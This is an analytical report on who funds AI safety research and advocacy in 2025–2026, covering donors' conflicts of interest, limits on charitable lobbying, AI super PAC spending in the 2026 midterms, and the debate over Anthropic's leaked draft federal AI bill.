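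Corrigibility, the study of how to build AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down, has a small dedicated fund. The fund paid out or awarded about $207,000 in the first nine months of 2026. In July, Coefficient announced a single $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution, nearly 800 times as much. Other funders may support corrigibility research under another name, so this comparison doesn't measure the field's total funding.

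Large organisations also receive far more than individuals and new projects. BlueDot Impact, Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund, which specialise in smaller grants, together expect to give about $23 million in 2026, just over 1% of the total. SFF's fast-grants programme has a budget of about $20 million, which would nearly double that amount.

Donors sometimes fill funding gaps that others leave. Tuna and Moskovitz stopped funding work on possible AI consciousness in 2024, but Macroscopic lists AI welfare among its priorities. Astralis funds safety research and governance in Asia and Europe, which it considers neglected.

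Coefficient's methods resemble Weaver's. It usually finds grantees through its own research rather than open applications. In September 2026 it also published a list of AI safety projects it wanted people to start, offering from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Anyone hoping to found an AI safety organisation now has a strong reason to begin with that list.

### Did donors narrow the field or create it?

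Critics argue that a few donors have defined AI safety around their own worries. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe a community that sustains itself through its own web forums, career advice, forecasts and prize competitions. The paper shows how the community spreads its ideas, but does not measure what its members would have studied with other funding.

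Other critics focus on company money in universities. Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies with the tobacco industry in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021). They argued that companies can use grants to improve their image, influence academics' research questions and find sympathetic experts.

Companies continue to support AI safety research. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years, for work on the safety and security of AI agents. Google DeepMind and several other funders together offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of systems with many AI agents. Mercor, which sells AI training data, committed $5 million to safety research but won't fund start-ups that also sell such data.

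These programmes show that companies help choose the topics, but not that they change the results. AI research appears to have no equivalent of the Cochrane review, and one would be hard to produce because AI studies vary much more than drug trials.

Defenders reply that the donors paid for work no one else would fund, and the early figures support them. According to another LessWrong post, quoted by Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, which probably made it the world's largest funder of that work. Because the field was so small, there was little outside money for a donor to crowd out.

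The defence is weaker now that Coefficient spends many times as much. Researchers may choose a topic because it pays, and universities may hire people who bring in grants, as Flexner feared in 1934. Yet many people still want money for other ideas. In 2026 a new open fund, grantmaking.ai, received 581 applications and supported 33 of them. Many of the rest may have been weak, but a field with so many unfunded applicants can't rely on one funder's judgement to find the good ones.

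### Judging a company whose shares pay the bills

Gifts from AI fortunes create a more direct conflict of interest when the recipient assesses AI companies. Suppose a nonprofit tests AI models for dangerous abilities on a budget of $20 million a year. Anthropic employees give it $30 million in shares, which it keeps to pay for future work. It then finds that Anthropic's newest model could help someone make a biological weapon. If publishing that finding delays the model's release and lowers the share price by 10%, the nonprofit's shares lose $3 million in value, equal to 15% of its yearly budget.

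The nonprofit could avoid that loss by selling the shares as soon as it received them, but it would still need donations next year. Those would come from the same employees, whose remaining stock would have lost value and who might resent the finding. If resentment led them to give less, the nonprofit could lose more than it would have from the fall in the share price.

Anthropic's matching programme strengthens the link. Under the original 3-to-1 terms, the company supplies three-quarters of each matched gift, so a safety group could truthfully say that its donors were private individuals while getting most of its money from Anthropic. Under the newer one-to-one match, the company supplies half.

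A funder's own wealth can create the same conflict. The OpenAI Foundation wants to fund research on the safety of AI models, and nearly all its assets are OpenAI shares. A grantee who exposed a serious fault in an OpenAI model could reduce the value of the foundation's assets.

Often the connection is less direct. The research group Epoch AI measures the abilities of models from competing companies. Epoch's *Funders* lists $34.6 million in grants from Coefficient since March 2025, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Coefficient's main donors were early investors in Anthropic, though they have since given up their stake. There is no sign that this has affected Epoch's results, but a rival of Anthropic that disliked a result could point to the connection.

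A donor who owns shares in AI companies may still support rules that could easily reduce their value. Tallinn led Anthropic's first major investment round in 2021, yet he wants speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. A donor's public positions are therefore worth checking as well as their investments.

### Safeguards and how they fail

| Safeguard | What it protects against | Main weakness |
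|---|---|---|
| Many funders | Losing everything when one donor leaves | Funders may share donors or advisers |
| Pooled funds | One donor's power over a grantee | The donors may all want the same thing |
| Selling shares at once | Losses when the price falls | Future gifts still depend on the company |
| Outside review | The funder's own blind spots | The funder may ignore the reviewers |
| Disclosure | Hidden conflicts | Naming the funder doesn't remove its influence |

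The safety research group FAR.AI raised more than $30 million in 2025 from many funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, SFF, Schmidt Sciences, a university research centre and a fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. If one leaves, FAR.AI still has the others. But Moskovitz now pays for much of both Coefficient's and SFF's giving, so two of the five could be affected if he changed his mind. Funders are also linked through their advisers. JueYan Zhang runs one of the smaller safety funds and sits on the advisory board of Schmidt's safety programme.

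**Pooled funds** put a manager between donors and researchers. Astralis combines money from more than a dozen donors and says none of them dominates. It also refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. That rule gives its grantees unusual protection, but if every fund adopted it, the field would lose access to most of the new AI wealth. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, by contrast, accepts money from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft as well as from philanthropic funders. A pool like this can stop one company from favouring its own critics or friends, but it offers less protection if all the companies would rather fund technical fixes than research on whether to slow down.

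**Selling shares at once** works best when the donor or grantmaker does it before any researcher gets the money. Coefficient goes further with its new investments in AI and biosecurity companies. By default, it gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets and has no role in judging AI. Coefficient expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. The policy keeps it from profiting when it funds work on AI rules, although it may still want the charity's shares to do well.

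Rockefeller's experience shows how little outside review can achieve. In 1934 Fosdick asked a panel of scientists to assess Weaver's programme. Flexner, the chair, attacked the whole idea of planning research this way. Fosdick wrote that he had got "very little" from the panel's reports. The programme continued, though with more caution in choosing projects.

SFF faces a different problem, which is that in a small field almost everyone qualified to review a grant has applied for one. It uses a dozen part-time reviewers to recommend grants, and in 2026 it added a panel of nine outside organisations to comment on disputed ones. One of them, FAR.AI, also receives SFF money. The panel's opinions are not binding, which limits the harm from conflicts of interest but also lets SFF disregard good advice.

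**Disclosure** takes little effort. Epoch, for example, lists every donation of $70,000 or more. This lets readers look for conflicts of interest, but they may still miss one if a donor-advised fund hides the original giver or if a donor's shareholdings are private. Disclosure has also had limited effect in medicine, where most trials already name their sponsors but sponsored trials still produce more favourable results.

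A donor could remove more of the pressure by selling the shares and paying for several years of work in advance. A payment of $100 million in cash would cover five years for the evaluator with a $20 million budget. The grant agreement could guarantee the evaluator's right to publish without the donor's approval. But the donor could no longer stop paying if the work was poor, and the evaluator would worry about renewal again as the fifth year approached.

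## How donors influence AI policy

A donor who wants a law on AI safety can pay for the research behind it, a specialist to advise the senators drafting it, a lobbyist to ask for their votes, and advertisements to help elect them. Tax-deductible money can cover the research, the specialist and a little of the lobbying, but not the advertisements.

### What charitable money may not buy

| Route | What it buys | Main legal limit | Tax-deductible? |
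|---|---|---|---|
| Grant to a think tank or university | Research, briefings and proposals | No campaigning, and only limited lobbying | Yes |
| Paid fellowship | A specialist in an agency or a congressional office | The fellow works for the host office, not the donor | Yes |
| Advocacy nonprofit | Unlimited lobbying and some election work | Elections may not be its main activity | No |
| Super PAC, a political action committee that takes gifts of any size | Advertisements for or against candidates | It may not give to candidates or coordinate with them | No |
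| Company lobbying | The company's own case to officials | The company must report its spending every quarter | No |

Charities under section 501(c)(3) may not support or oppose any candidate. They may lobby, which means pressing for or against specific legislation, as long as it is not a substantial part of their work. Most can choose a clearer limit, which is 20% of the first $500,000 of their budget plus a falling percentage of the rest, up to $1 million a year. A think tank reaches that maximum with a budget of $17 million, so one with $100 million may not spend more on lobbying. Private foundations pay a penalty tax if they lobby or earmark a grant for lobbying, but they can give general support to a charity that lobbies.

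Charities can still do a lot to influence policy within these limits. A think tank can publish a study that favours a particular bill, provided it sets out the evidence fairly and doesn't tell readers to call their senators. Tax law also doesn't count advice on regulations or executive orders as lobbying, because neither is legislation. A founder can therefore take a deduction for paying experts to help an agency write AI rules, but not for paying a lobbyist to win votes for the same rules in Congress.

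### The fellowship dispute of 2023

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit founded in 2022, pays people with technical knowledge to work in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows. In October 2023 Politico reported that Horizon fellows were working at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments, and for the House science and Senate commerce committees.

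Critics told Politico that this network was drawing attention from present harms, such as biased software, to speculative catastrophes. They also argued that licensing powerful AI models, an idea popular in the network, would protect leading companies. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor along with Cari Tuna, had invested in one of those companies, Anthropic. Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon was independent and did not push fellows towards a policy agenda.

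That December, Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, had helped with President Biden's executive order on AI. Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year. Politico also found that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other technology companies were supporting a separate group of AI fellows in Congress. Any objection to outside funders paying fellows' salaries therefore applies to technology companies as well as to AI safety donors.

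The reporting established who paid the fellows and where they worked. It did not show that any fellow had changed the content of a rule the host office wrote. That would be hard to show, because a fellow may be the only person in an office who understands the subject, and staff rarely record who suggested a clause.

Horizon has kept recruiting fellows, but the original complaint weakened in 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's order that January, so whatever influence RAND had on it did not last, and Moskovitz and Tuna gave up their Anthropic shares later that year. Meanwhile, AI donors began spending far larger sums on elections.

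### Two networks, two views of regulation

Leading the Future, a super PAC with an affiliated committee for each party, launched in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state AI laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors.

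Leading the Future told NOTUS that it and its affiliates, including advocacy nonprofits, had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported that the group's federal filings covered only $50.8 million of that. Advocacy nonprofits generally don't have to name their donors, so the public can't trace all of the remaining money to its donors.

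Former congressmen Chris Stewart, a Republican, and Brad Carson, a Democrat, founded Public First Action, an advocacy nonprofit with its own super PACs, to support stronger AI safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Canelakes classes both donations as policy spending, not charity. In the February announcement, Anthropic (2026) listed the group's four priorities: transparency from AI developers, a federal framework that overrides state laws only if it is stronger, export controls on AI chips, and rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks.

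That announcement did not mention a ban on election spending. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) treated the gift as campaign money. In July, however, Anthropic (2026) said neither gift could be used to influence a candidate's election.

The restriction may have less effect than it seems to. Suppose an advocacy group has $40 million from other donors and plans to spend half on public education and half on elections. If a company then gives it $20 million for education only, the group can spend all $40 million of its other money on elections. This doubles its election spending without breaking the company's rule. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), so it had plenty of other money to shift in this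 way. Whether it did so is not public.

Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, which received it in May and was free to spend it for or against candidates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). His gift was 4% of what Andreessen alone gave to the other side.

Much less is known about other Anthropic shareholders and staff. Moskovitz has given tens of millions of dollars to help Democrats since 2016, mainly to defeat Donald Trump, not to pass AI laws. Carson has said that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X have donated to Public First Action, but the group does not publish a donor list. Federal filings list the employer of anyone who gives more than $200 to a candidate or super PAC, so a researcher could add up those gifts by Anthropic staff, though the total would omit gifts to advocacy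 nonprofits.

### What the money achieved in the 2026 elections

AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found from federal records that the two main networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on one man.

That man was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, and ran for Congress in Manhattan. In February, Public First's Democratic arm put in $450,000 to support him, after Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). By the June primary, the totals had grown to more than $8.1 million against him and about $15 million for him, by Stan's count. Bores, Leading the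 Future's main target, came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1m against Bores, about $15m for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8m from Leading the Future's network for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
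| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost the general election |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary | Buckhout lost the general election |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (R) in his primary | Ricketts won |

Most of the smaller figures come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), which gives a lower sum for South Carolina, nearly $4.1 million. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress. The national swing could explain both Leading the Future's loss in South Carolina and Public First's win in Colorado.

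Both networks mostly avoided close general elections. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested ones by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mainly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million left. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that it had also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which a watchdog alleges broke federal disclosure rules.

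When a super PAC spends in safe seats, its win rate is nearly meaningless as a measure of influence. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that AI groups copied, advertised a 92% success rate. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Backing likely winners may still earn a donor goodwill, but it doesn't show that the donor can decide an election.

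### Are AI donors buying rules that suit them?

People who suspect AI donors of self-interest need to show that the rules these donors support would benefit their companies. Some of Anthropic's priorities would benefit Anthropic. Chip export controls make it harder for Chinese rivals to catch up, and the July announcement also calls for action against distillation, in which a rival trains its model on a better model's answers.

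Other priorities would cost Anthropic money. It wants governments to check companies' safety claims, impose fines and be able to block dangerous models. Anthropic argues that such rules mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It would apply transparency rules only to developers of the most powerful models, which weakens the charge that it wants to overload small competitors with paperwork. Anthropic could still gain an advantage, because a large company can afford outside testing more easily than a newcomer building its first powerful model.

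Anthropic has taken positions on state bills between those of its rivals and those of the safety groups. In 2024 Encode, an advocacy group, cosponsored California's SB 1047 with an affiliate of the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded. The bill would have required developers to guard against catastrophic harm from their largest models. Anthropic wanted it changed so that the state could act only after harm had occurred. After legislators weakened the bill, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI opposed it. The governor vetoed it. A year later Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder transparency bill, which passed.

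The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes another disagreement, over a Massachusetts proposal to make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months. Anthropic's break with its competitors suggests that it wasn't simply seeking the cheapest rules.

### The leaked draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Its publication gave outsiders an unusual chance to compare the company's public position with the legal text it was offering in private.

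Under the draft bill, an independent evaluator that found a new model posed an imminent danger, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, would have to alert the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The government could block the model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Commerce would then have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluator.

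Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July. Both require outside evaluations and override some state laws on advanced AI. But Anthropic's draft lets evaluators certify themselves, never allows the Commerce Department to set standards for them, and stops states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. It requires the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer but, as Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out, not the harm from leaving the model on the market.

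Hashim says the draft had better provisions than FRONTIER on company security, models that escape their developers' control, and AI that automates AI research.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the draft turned some of the company's published proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out others it also wants. He promised to revise the section on state laws. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that a draft need not contain everything its sponsor wants, but objects to Anthropic starting from such weak terms.

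The draft is good evidence that Anthropic's interests affect the rules it proposes. In February, Anthropic praised Public First Action for opposing federal override of state laws "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards". By October, it was offering to override those laws in exchange for a federal power to block models, though critics considered that power too hard to use. Anthropic may also have acted out of fear of the government. Hashim says the executive branch had targeted the company, which now wanted to protect itself.

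The reaction is also evidence that safety money has not silenced Anthropic's critics. Hashim links to criticism from Bores, whom the Anthropic-backed network had spent about $15 million trying to elect. Staff at LawAI, a legal research group, and AVERI, which works on auditing AI companies, also criticised the draft. Both groups have received money from Coefficient, and AVERI has also accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies.

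This was a fairly easy test of independence, because most Anthropic staff could not yet give away their shares. A group that received a tenth of its budget from Anthropic staff in 2026 might receive half in 2028. Public First Action, which received $40 million from Anthropic itself, is a harder test. By its stated priorities, it should oppose any version of the bill that overrides state laws without replacing them with stronger federal ones.

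### Do safety donors only balance the industry?

Defenders of safety donors argue that someone has to counter the industry's spending. When Anthropic announced its first gift, it wrote that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing safeguards. Leading the Future started earlier and raised more, but by late June safety groups had spent nearly $28 million on elections and their opponents $22 million, according to a Transformer count quoted in Fortune (2026). In Bores's race, his supporters outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one.

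The defence is stronger for lobbying than for elections. In 2024, before either network existed, Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying, compared with under $2 million for OpenAI and under $1 million for Anthropic. These totals cover all lobbying, and Meta lobbies on many issues besides AI, but they still suggest that safety donors face a bigger spending gap in lobbying than in elections.

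### The objection to private money

A third group of critics would object even if safety donors were sincere and outnumbered. Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, calls super PACs such as Leading the Future "corporate supremacist" because they raise large sums and use them to punish politicians who support rules the donors dislike. An individual may give a candidate at most $3,500 per election, so about 6,600 people would have to give the maximum to match the $23 million that the two AI networks spent on Bores's primary.

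Safety donors can reply that if they stopped spending, only the industry's money would be left. That gives them a reason to take part under the present rules without justifying those rules. A donor who accepts the objection could pay for lobbying to limit super PACs, or at least fund only groups that name all their donors.

The Anthropic cofounders' charitable pledges leave them with money they could spend on politics. Charities can't spend the pledged 80% on elections, but the remaining 20% was worth about $28 billion at the offer price, and the Public Benefit Fund's bar on political use doesn't apply to it. If the cofounders spent 1% of that remainder on politics, they would spend $280 million, three and a half times what all AI super PACs spent on congressional races in 2026.

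### Does the spending change laws?

Research on American politics gives modest support to the idea that money buys policy. In 2003 the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of campaign contributions and votes in Congress. In roughly three out of four, contributions had no significant effect or had the opposite of the expected effect. These studies mostly covered gifts within legal limits, and members of Congress may respond differently to a super PAC with $100 million.

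Money has a clearer effect on access. In 2013, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman ran an experiment with an advocacy group seeking meetings with 191 congressional offices. When the group revealed that the attendees were donors, senior officials took part three to four times as often. Access matters most on technical subjects such as AI, where few members of Congress know enough to write a bill without help.

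Advertising may matter more in primaries than in general elections because primary voters can't rely on party labels. In 2018 the same two researchers combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. The AI networks' focus on primaries was therefore reasonable, although it did not prevent Bores's defeat.

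Recent AI laws don't show that the richer side wins. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI regulation that much of the industry had wanted. In November 2026 voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reported. Bores told Sledge that the money spent on his race had raised AI's profile as an issue, an effect Leading the Future can't have intended. Even Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

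Failed campaigns can still influence laws by frightening other politicians. Leading the Future named Bores as its first target in late 2025, while his RAISE Act awaited the governor's signature. She signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's milder law. The threat of election spending may have contributed, but so may ordinary lobbying or a wish to match California. If the FRONTIER Act reaches a vote, comparing members' votes with their positions before the 2026 spending began would provide better evidence.
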